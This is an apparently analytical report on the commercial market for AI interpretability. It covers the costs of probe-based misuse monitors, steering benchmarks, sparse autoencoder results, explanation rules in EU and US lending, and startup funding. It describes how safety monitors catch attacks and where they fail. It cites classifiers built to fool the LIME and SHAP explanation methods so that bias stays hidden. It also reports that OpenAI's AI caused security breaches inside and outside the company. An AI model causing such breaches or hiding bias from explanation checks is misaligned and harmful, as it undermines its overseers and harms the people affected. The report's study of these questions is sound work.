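This detector reached an F1 score of 96 percent, where F1 combines the share of personal details found with the share of flagged items that were personal details. The same Llama model scored 51 percent when Goodfire simply prompted it to do the job. Goodfire says the detector costs between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much to run as language models with comparable accuracy, though its customer page starts the range at a fifteenth. The largest saving is relative to Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model that few companies would choose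 for this task. The tenfold saving over GPT-5 Mini is probably closer to what a buyer would see.

The team also fine-tuned DeBERTa, an older and considerably smaller language model, on the same task. This cheaper detector matched the probes at finding a personal detail's exact boundaries and beat them when a partial match was enough. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. But it argues that once a sidecar is running, each further probe costs almost nothing and leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas a fine-tuned detector needs retraining or a second model to detect anything new. That argument is reasonable for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but weak for one that only wants to find personal data.

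Rakuten deployed the probes, which is better evidence of demand than a demonstration on an open model. Goodfire doesn't report what Rakuten paid, or whether Rakuten considered the fine-tuned model instead.

### A million checks a day

Suppose a product handles a million requests a day and a small language model checks each one. If the checker reads 2,000 tokens per request, including its instructions, at $0.10 per million tokens, each check costs $0.0002, ignoring the cost of its one-word verdict. Assume also that a probe on the product's own model costs one ten-thousandth as much, in line with Google's comparison, and that in a cascade the probe passes 8 percent of requests to the language model.

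| Method | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small model checks every request | $200 | $73,000 |
| Probe checks every request | $0.02 | $7 |
| Probe checks every request, small model checks the doubtful 8 percent | $16.02 | about $5,850 |

At a million requests a day, the cascade saves about $67,000 a year in computing. But someone has to collect labelled examples, train the probe and set its thresholds, then repeat much of this whenever the product moves to a new model with different activations. If this work costs $200,000 a year more than maintaining a prompted checker, the cascade loses money at that volume and breaks even at about three million requests a day. At 100 million, it saves around $6.5 million a year after paying the staff. With a more expensive checker, at $1 per million tokens, the cascade would break even at about 300,000 requests a day, though falling model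 prices would raise that number.

A monitor's mistakes can cost more than the computing it uses. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary requests and Flash 0.3 percent, which would mean about 7,000 and 3,000 false alarms a day. If each false alarm costs the company five cents in complaints and lost business, the probe's extra 4,000 would cost $200 a day and cancel the entire saving from using it alone. The company could raise the probe's threshold, but then it would miss more attacks. So although the probe alone looks almost free in the table, the cascade looks like the better product.

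A company without access to its main model's activations has to run its probe on a sidecar, a second model whose activations it can read. A sidecar about the size of the small checker costs nearly as much to run as the checker itself, so the probe saves money only if the small checker is too inaccurate and the company would otherwise have to use a much larger model.

### Steering against a written instruction

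To change how a model behaves, a developer can usually just tell it what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well steering competes with this. They took 500 concepts and measured how well different methods could bring each one into a model's answers to unrelated instructions, for example by making it mention baseball in a poem. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept (*C*), how well it followed the original instruction (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The combined score is the harmonic mean,

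*score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)*

and it is zero if any of the parts is zero. A method that works baseball into every line but produces gibberish therefore gets nothing.

Averaged over the tested settings, prompting scored 0.894 and steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165, with several forms of fine-tuning in between. Detecting concepts in activations worked much better than steering by changing activations. On a separate test of concept detection, probes and differences between average activations did best, which fits the success of probes in monitoring.

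Part of the poor result for sparse autoencoders came from choosing the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that most features either respond to a concept in the input or influence what the model writes, and that few do both. A feature that activates on text about baseball may do little to make the model write about baseball. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. Sparse autoencoders then beat the other activation-based methods at one of the two layers tested and reached 90.7 percent of the best such method's score at the other. By AxBench's figures, they still score only a little over half as high as prompting.

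Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got similar gains by relabelling the features. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. Some scores came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but prompting remained ahead. Their procedure starts from features that happen to have a clear meaning, so a customer who wants a particular behaviour may find no feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it less useful in production, though still useful to researchers who want to check what a feature means. They add that prompting can seem an unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions,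 but a buyer has no reason to correct for that.

The best steering results so far come from copying what a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answers through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas the usual steering methods push equally hard on every token. They therefore trained a method that replaces the activations *x* at each token with

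*x + α · max(0, w·x + b) · z*

where *z* is the direction of the desired behaviour, *α* sets the overall strength, and the middle term is a small probe that decides from the activations how hard to push at that token. The strongest version does this at every layer and learns to reproduce the activations that the prompt would have caused.

That version beat prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte collected the scores below, which are for concepts taken from layer 20 of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

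| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | Gemma 2, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature, as first tested | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Steering that imitates a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The margin on the larger model is small and doesn't carry over to every task. On formatting instructions, such as answering in a given number of sections, prompting the 9-billion-parameter Gemma produced the right format 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.9 percent for the best steering method. Some of those instructions include a number that this kind of steering can't represent. On the remaining instructions, the strongest steering methods beat prompting on most of the models tested.

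*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test of 23 methods, including the prompt-imitating one, on the same two Gemma models. It measured how well each method produced the intended concept and how much it damaged fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. Some methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these had more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, steering often still produced the intended concept, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. The two models are fairly small, and the ranking of methods depends partly on how the paper combined the different kinds of damage. Even so, a company would worry about an unnoticed drop in accuracy in a live product.

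Steering is more promising as an addition to a prompt. When Heyman and Vandeputte used both together, the 9-billion-weight Gemma followed the formatting instructions 93.1 percent of the time, up from 85.7 percent, with almost no loss of coherence. For Mistral 7B, another open model, the figure rose from 61.8 to 85.5 percent, but its coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5. Steering also has an adjustable strength setting, which a written instruction lacks. These advantages matter to a company that runs its own model and can't get a prompt to work reliably. Most others can just use a successful prompt instead of a steering method that learns to imitate it.

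Goodfire offered a public interface for steering Llama 3 with sparse autoencoder features. The company has since deprecated the interface and its API, according to a February 2026 notice on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that launched it. Goodfire may have moved on to other products, but it would probably have kept the interface if many users had been paying for feature steering.

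### What sparse autoencoders are still good for

Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing for monitoring. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the autoencoders' features help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. If the features correspond to real concepts, they should help, because a detector built on "asks for help hurting someone" should transfer to new wording better than one built on incidental patterns. Probes that used the features did worse than plain linear probes, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

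*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed to help with tasks such as finding poor-quality data and spotting misleading correlations, but simpler methods gave similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe their findings as substantially more negative than those in an earlier post on the same subject.

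The Rakuten detector is an exception, since its autoencoder probes generalized from invented to real messages much better than ordinary probes did. This surprised Goodfire, which suggests that the change in data may have been larger than in earlier studies, and that the Japanese text, the smaller autoencoder or the need to label individual tokens may also have contributed. On English text alone, ordinary probes did better. One deployment with several unusual features isn't enough to overturn the other results, but it suggests that a buyer should test both kinds of probe on its own data.

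Other researchers question what the negative results prove. Sam Marks, in a LessWrong exchange about the Google DeepMind work, argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not yield probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. If he is right, these tests show that sparse autoencoders make mediocre classifiers, but not whether they describe a model well. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, think the technique may be a powerful way to find concepts nobody has thought of, even if it is weak for acting on concepts already named.

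This distinction fits the commercial evidence. Rakuten knew it was looking for phone numbers, so a fine-tuned classifier could compete with interpretability methods. Goodfire's data-debugging tool uses sparse autoencoders to search training sets for unanticipated faults, where developers have no list of targets to train a classifier on.

It is less certain how much sparse autoencoders discover. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate into features. A customer can still benefit from a tool that finds a few important faults and misses the rest, but shouldn't treat a clean result as evidence that no faults exist.

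### Who would pay for which technique

Probes have the strongest commercial case, especially for companies that run their own models and handle millions of requests a day. Many of those companies can build probes themselves, as Google and Anthropic did. An outside seller is more likely to find customers among companies like Rakuten, which need a sidecar model running alongside their main one, but it has to compete there with small fine-tuned classifiers. Sparse autoencoders have a plausible market in discovery, and steering has a narrow one as a supplement to prompts.

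The techniques with the best commercial case are also among the simplest. Researchers have been training linear probes on neural networks since at least 2016. Making a probe work in production did take research, as the failure on long inputs showed, but Google had its own reasons to do that research, and it had the traffic and expert-labelled attacks it needed. Some of that research is already automated. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs with a language model, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.53 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the 2.64 percent of the researchers' hand-designed probe.

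A grant to make misuse probes slightly cheaper or more accurate would therefore probably pay for work the labs are already able and motivated to do. Probes still perform unevenly on unfamiliar inputs, but companies have a direct interest in fixing that for the kinds of misuse they already monitor.

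## Check whether explanation laws create demand for it

Companies choose probes mainly because they are cheap. A law that requires explanations could create a different kind of demand, because a company would have to buy something that satisfies the law or stop using the model. Amodei makes this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, noting that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, which keeps opaque models out of that work.

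But a company with a legal duty to explain will normally look for the cheapest way to comply. Whether the duty creates demand for interpretability therefore depends on who has to explain what to whom, and on whether documents and tests of inputs and outputs are enough to comply.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The maker of a high-risk system, to the organisation using it | How to interpret and use the system's output | Applies to lending from 2 December 2027 |
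| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to a person it affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably the same date |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | A company that automates a decision, to the person concerned | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | In force since 2018 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender, to a refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | In force |
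| US guidance on model risk | A bank's model developers, to its own reviewers | Why the model is sound for its purpose | Revised in April 2026, not enforceable |

### European rules

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 13, the maker must design such a system so that a bank can interpret its output, and must supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known limitations. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". The article doesn't mention weights or activations. A maker could probably meet most of these requirements with a good manual, test results and a display of the factors behind each score.

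Technical standards will largely determine what "interpret" means in practice, because the law presumes that a system built to the official European standards complies. Those standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have applied to lending from August 2026. The rules will now apply from December 2027 to sensitive uses such as lending, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's June press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes the changes as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions, and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined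 EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they only provide more time. If so, companies have a reason to delay spending on compliance but not to cancel it.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that rely on a high-risk system and seriously affect them. December 2027 seems the more natural start date, because the right covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. But someone could argue that it has applied since August 2026, along with most of the Act, because it sits outside the chapter that contains Article 13 and the Parliament's timeline doesn't list it separately. In either case, the person is entitled to learn what part the system played and what mattered in the decision, which a bank can usually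 find out without examining the model's internals.

The GDPR already gives people a similar right when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by computer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled on what the company has to tell them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides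 how much the customer may see.

This ruling favours black-box methods. A company can change one fact in the application, run the model again and report the result, whereas a full account of the network's internal mechanism would resemble the technical description that the court found inadequate. Interpretability could still help if someone disputes whether the company's simple account matches the procedure "actually applied". But demand would then come from occasional litigation and audits, a much smaller market than providing an explanation to every customer.

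The GDPR duty applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank can try to avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The court narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part.

### American rules

Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses an application has to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons have to describe factors the lender actually considered, and the official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. The commentary also says the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the duty is limited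 to identifying which inputs mattered.

For a few years, US regulators seemed to be asking for more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions. The CFPB also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. Interpretability could plausibly supply such a check. But the CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other documents, and the circular is still on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

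Even after the withdrawal, Regulation B itself requires lenders to give accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the CFPB didn't dispute the conclusions of the documents it withdrew. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the notice calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final". For now, though, lenders have less reason to expect federal scrutiny of their explanation methods.

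Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when AI affects decisions about customers, show customers the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A bank needs good records to do this, but it doesn't need to know how the AI gets from the data to the decision.

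Guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty model, looks more promising because it concerns experts checking a model rather than customers reading a letter. Under SR 11-7, the main US guidance from 2011 until April 2026, banks were expected to have independent staff challenge their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The new text lists "interpretability measures" as one possible way to assess whether a model's design is sound, and comparison with other models as an alternative. Supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

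A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI (systems that take actions) as new and changing fast. The guidance therefore mentions interpretability only for simpler models, where banks least need the mechanistic kind. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to control the excluded systems because other rules on how they use AI outputs haven't changed. The piece is right about the duty to give reasons for refusing a loan, but that doesn't make interpretability a requirement.

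The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general. The framework covers lending, and the OCC describes it in a footnote as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of several factors in judging how risky a use is, along with reversibility, data sensitivity and effects on customers. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

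Examiners can still influence what banks buy by asking questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes the questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations that the umbrella group for state regulators published in September. State regulators supervise about 79 percent of US banks. A bank that expects these questions will probably start with its inventory and paperwork.

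### One refused loan, scored two ways

Suppose a US bank uses a scorecard that awards points for four facts and approves anyone with at least 150. An applicant gets 105. One method that the commentary to Regulation B accepts is to compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
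|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | 20 | 48 | −28 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Late payments in the past two years | One | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| Length of credit history | 9 years | 45 | 41 | +4 |

The bank could write that it refused the loan because the applicant had too much debt relative to income and had spent too little time in their current job. If the scorecard awards 65 points for debt payments below 25 percent of income, the bank could also tell a European applicant that reducing payments to that level would alone have raised the score to exactly 150. Both explanations come directly from the scorecard, so there is no neural network to interpret.

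Now suppose the bank replaces its points system with a language model that reads the whole application, including a letter explaining that the applicant had a 14-month gap in employment after having a baby. The model gives a probability that the bank should approve the loan, and the bank refuses any application below 50 percent. Regulation B still requires the same kind of notice, but there are no points to compare.

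An input-attribution method estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. SHAP, one of the most widely used, is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings by averaging what each member adds across every order in which the members could join. To use SHAP here, the bank replaces the debts, the letter or both with typical versions and runs the model again.

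| Debts | Letter | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 80% |
| Actual | Typical | 50% |
| Typical | Actual | 70% |
| Actual | Actual | 20% |

The debts reduce the probability by 30 points if they change first and by 50 points if the letter has already changed. Their contribution is the average,

*½ × [(50 − 80) + (20 − 70)] = −40 points*

and the letter's is

*½ × [(70 − 80) + (20 − 50)] = −20 points*

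Together they account for the whole fall from 80 to 20 percent. With *n* parts there are *2ⁿ* combinations, over a million for 20 parts, so the software runs only a sample of them. Other attribution methods use gradients, which requires access to the model's weights, but they also produce a ranking of inputs.

This gives the bank most of what it needs to write its notice. The debts are the main reason. When the bank runs the same procedure on the letter's sentences, it finds that the one about the 14-month gap hurt the application, so it could give "gap in employment" as the second reason. But the model's output might have depended on the mention of the baby rather than the gap. If so, the stated reason would be false, and the refusal could be illegal, because US law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or to make assumptions about whether an applicant will have children.

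A black-box test can help here too. The bank changes the sentence to say that the applicant spent the same 14 months studying, then runs the model again. If the probability rises to 50 percent, mentioning the baby had lowered it. The test costs almost nothing, and a lawyer can understand it.

With mechanistic interpretability, the bank could check whether the model represents the applicant as a mother and whether that representation affects the decision. Staff could train a probe for it, look for related features with a sparse autoencoder, then suppress them and see whether the answer changes. This could reveal that the model also inferred motherhood from nursery fees in the bank statements, which nobody had thought to alter. It could also expose a misleading attribution. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes biased classifiers designed to give innocuous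 outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the attributions hid the bias. A bank is unlikely to build such a classifier for itself, but it might buy one.

Interpretability may be most clearly useful for fixing bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job applicants. Once they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between races or sexes, and instructions not to discriminate didn't reliably prevent it. Removing the directions for race and sex from the models' activations cut the differences to below 2.5 percent in every case. They had found the bias by comparing matched applications, a black-box method, and needed the models' internals only for the repair. Discrimination law would give a lender with the same problem a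 reason to pay for the same repair, and the rules on explanation would add little to that reason.

A bank that rents a closed model can run only black-box tests. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may keep code, data and methods private, but still asks banks to validate these products.

### What companies worry about and what they use

In *Building AI Trust* (2024), McKinsey reports that 40 percent of respondents to its global survey considered explainability a key risk of adopting generative AI, but only 17 percent said their organisations were working to reduce it. The survey covered 1,363 people in February and March 2024. The 17 percent figure doesn't measure spending, because someone whose company wrote a policy on explaining AI decisions could truthfully say it was working on the problem.

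*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024), a survey that received 118 responses from financial firms, comes closer to showing what companies use. Among firms using AI, 81 percent used some explainability method. The most common methods were feature importance (72 percent), which ranks inputs by their effect on a model, and SHAP (64 percent). Almost half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and many attributed this to models supplied by other companies.

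Neither survey reports how much companies spend on explainability, but the British results suggest that a larger budget would go toward common attribution methods. These are available as free software and work on most kinds of model, and compliance staff already know how to present the results. A grant to improve them would probably overlap with work that banks and their suppliers already have reasons to do. There is much less evidence that compliance budgets pay for mechanistic research, so they give a funder little reason to expect that work to happen without a grant.

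### Reasons to invest and reasons to hold back

Regulation can create spending. Delaney and colleagues list explainability rules among the reasons an AI company might do safety research. The old bank guidance also led to spending, but on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Startups sell compliance tools to companies that expect such costs. A rule that mentions explanation in general terms seems likely to lead to the same kind of spending, because examiners can check documents more easily than claims about a model's features.

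Regulators could also reasonably expect more of companies as interpretability tools improve. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, the people supervising a high-risk system should be able to interpret its output, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". A company that develops a better method may therefore raise the standard that it and its competitors have to meet. It may also create evidence against itself, since a record showing that its model responded to an applicant's sex would help someone suing it.

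Some banks worried about inviting new rules in this way when US regulators asked them about machine learning. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, an article on the news site Risk.net, reports that they feared their answers would lead to restrictions on models that are hard to explain. That shows reluctance to disclose, but it doesn't show that any bank abandoned an interpretability tool, and a bank that did would have little reason to announce it. The incentive to hold back is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

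Companies can also try to prevent rules by claiming that the problem no longer exists. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI, told a House of Lords inquiry in written evidence that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, in which the logic behind a model's conclusions isn't visible. It said this to reassure the inquiry about open-source models.

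Interpretability researchers disagreed, and their results at the time didn't support the claim. Anthropic's best-known result that year, *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted features from 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and didn't explain even that whole model. Two years later, Sharkey and colleagues published a long survey of the field's unsolved problems, and Amodei was describing reliable detection of most model problems as a goal for 2027. The claim was also risky for an opponent of regulation, because a legislator who believed explanations were now available would have had good reason to require every company to produce them.

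Pending European standards on high-risk systems and possible new US banking guidance could change how much demand the law creates. The European standards could treat attribution and documentation as sufficient or require evidence from a model's internals. When US regulators published the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) in April, they said they planned to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. If later guidance covered language models and kept the existing reference to interpretability measures, large banks would have a regulatory reason to ask their suppliers for access to model internals.

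## Count the money going into interpretability startups

Since 2023, investors have put about $250 million into startups whose main product depends on examining a model's internals. Goodfire raised $207 million of it. The money has to last several years, and much of it will pay for salespeople, product engineers and computing, so a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars faces less competition than the total implies. Some of the money comes from investors who want AI to be safer and might have invested even if they doubted that customers would pay much.

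### Which companies count

The table below covers companies whose business depends on reading, altering or designing what happens inside a model. It leaves out firms whose software only records a model's inputs, outputs and training statistics, such as Weights & Biases, which sells monitoring dashboards and was acquired by the cloud company CoreWeave in March 2025. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, lists Weights & Biases as a competitor of Goodfire, and the two may well compete for customers with a single debugging budget. But customers can use dashboards without paying for an explanation of a model's activations, so dashboard sales are weak evidence of demand for interpretability.

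Market forecasts have the same problem. Contrary Research cites an estimate that the "explainable AI" market would be worth about $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030. A market that size presumably consists mostly of the attribution, monitoring and compliance software that banks and other companies already use.

| Company | Product | Money raised | Investors | Known customers and partners |
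|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire (founded 2024) | Tools for debugging, training and monitoring models | $7 million, August 2024; $50 million, April 2025, at a $200 million valuation; $150 million, February 2026, at $1.25 billion | Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures and B Capital led one round each; others include Anthropic and Eric Schmidt | Rakuten, Prima Mente, Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Microsoft |
| Resect AI | NeuroWave, tools to catch and correct hallucinations inside the model | $25 million, September 2026 | Private equity investors | None known |
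| Guide Labs | Language models built to be interpretable; Clarity, June 2026 | $9.3 million, reported by December 2025 | Initialized Capital (lead), Y Combinator and others | None known |
| Tilde (founded 2024) | Sieve, for controlling models with sparse autoencoders; later, infrastructure for training interpretability models | $8 million by August 2025 | Khosla Ventures | None known |
| Wisent AI (founded 2025) | Guardrails that read and change activations | £250,000 to £500,000 by August 2025 | Entrepreneur First, Transpose | None known |
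| Reticular AI (founded 2024) | Tools for explaining and steering protein models | Unknown | Unknown | None known |

The figures for Tilde and Wisent, and Goodfire's 2025 valuation, come from Contrary Research's profile of Goodfire, which only goes up to August 2025, so the table may omit later rounds. It probably also omits startups that shut down before anyone wrote about them, since small companies rarely announce it.

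Guide Labs' seed round is easy to count twice because two sources report slightly different amounts. The company gives $9.3 million, while Chowdhry (2025), in *Guide Labs*, reported $9 million with the same lead investor. Both figures almost certainly refer to the same round.

### Products that are new or have changed

Guide Labs has built its own 8-billion-parameter language model, designed so that people can follow how it reaches an answer. It doesn't sell a tool for inspecting other companies' models, so customers who want the explanations have to use its model, and Guide Labs has to compete with other suppliers of small language models on quality and price. Guide Labs' *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems* introduces Clarity, which identifies the part of a prompt responsible for the output. Banks already get something similar from free attribution software, so Clarity would have to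 be more accurate or easier to use to have a commercial advantage.

Resect AI, based in Washougal, Washington, is trying to sell hallucination detection. GeekWire reports that its technology works inside the model while it generates text, whereas ordinary monitoring tools check the finished answer. According to SiliconANGLE, the founders first tried to build a better model, then turned to tools that intercept misbehaviour. The company also plans an audit product, a "polygraph for neural networks", though polygraphs are unreliable. Pulse 2.0's *Resect AI Launches Out Of Stealth With $25 Million In Funding* describes the products as forthcoming, so the investors were paying for development and a sales effort before the company had much to sell.

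Tilde changed its business after about a year. In December 2024 it released Sieve, a pipeline for controlling models with sparse autoencoders, a week before Goodfire launched its rival product, Ember. By August 2025, Contrary Research described Tilde's focus as infrastructure that spreads the cost of training interpretability models, such as systems for collecting activations. The customers for this infrastructure would mostly be other people doing interpretability. Their spending is a poor sign of demand from ordinary businesses, because it may come from the same investors and grants that fund interpretability.

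Goodfire has changed direction too. When it announced its first round in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), it promised developers precise control over a model's output and less need for retraining or trial-and-error prompting. It offered this through Ember, a self-service product priced by the token. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated its public steering interface, and in that month's funding announcement it wrote of engaging "deeply and selectively" with organisations that build high-stakes or frontier systems. In May, it announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, an outside audit of security controls that large companies often require of their suppliers. Goodfire seems to have moved from selling small amounts of steering to many developers to selling closer help to a few large clients. That would make sense, since a written prompt often works better than steering.

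### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

The strongest sign of demand for an interpretability startup is OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion for the startup, about four times its February valuation. While OpenAI's staff struggled over the summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, its leaders, including CEO Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times.

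The talks covered either an acquisition or a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way. "Valuable" could mean that the founders thought they could do more good by working with several labs, or that shareholders expected a higher price later.

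The companies' public agreement is much narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. Their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

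If OpenAI is paying for that work, Goodfire has a frontier lab as a customer for the kind of debugging it has so far demonstrated mostly on open models. That would partly ease a concern in Contrary Research's profile, which lists in-house teams among Goodfire's main risks because the labs that most need interpretability can afford to build it themselves. OpenAI could have done the work in-house but still sought outside help after the breaches.

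OpenAI's possible $5 billion purchase of Goodfire is harder to interpret. Goodfire had about 40 employees, so OpenAI would have paid around $125 million per person. The price must have mostly reflected scarce researchers, their technology and the advantage of getting them before a competitor did. The money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders. Interpretability research would have gained only what OpenAI then chose to spend on it, and the researchers might have published less.

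The timing also matters to a safety funder. OpenAI became interested after people had noticed a failure that presumably embarrassed the company. It may be much less willing to pay to look for failures that haven't yet caused trouble.

### Turning a funding round into a research budget

A funding round raises money that a startup expects to last several years. The startup's valuation is the price per share in that round multiplied by the total number of shares. When investors put $150 million into Goodfire at a $1.25 billion valuation, they bought roughly 12 percent of the company. The remaining $1.1 billion is the notional value of shares that nobody bought in that round, so Goodfire can't spend it on research.

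Not all of the $150 million goes to research, either. *Goodfire* (Chowdhry, 2026) lists research, the next version of the company's main product and expansion among the plans for the money. The company's hiring suggests that expansion is a large part of this. In June 2026, the jobs database TrueUp showed 23 openings at Goodfire. At least 13 were in marketing, sales, business operations and human resources, and four were for software engineers.

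A rough estimate of the annual research budget needs only two assumptions:

*research budget per year = (money raised ÷ years it has to last) × share spent on research*

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years the $150 million lasts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total spending per year | $37.5 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Share spent on research | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Research budget per year | $15 million | $25 million | $45 million |

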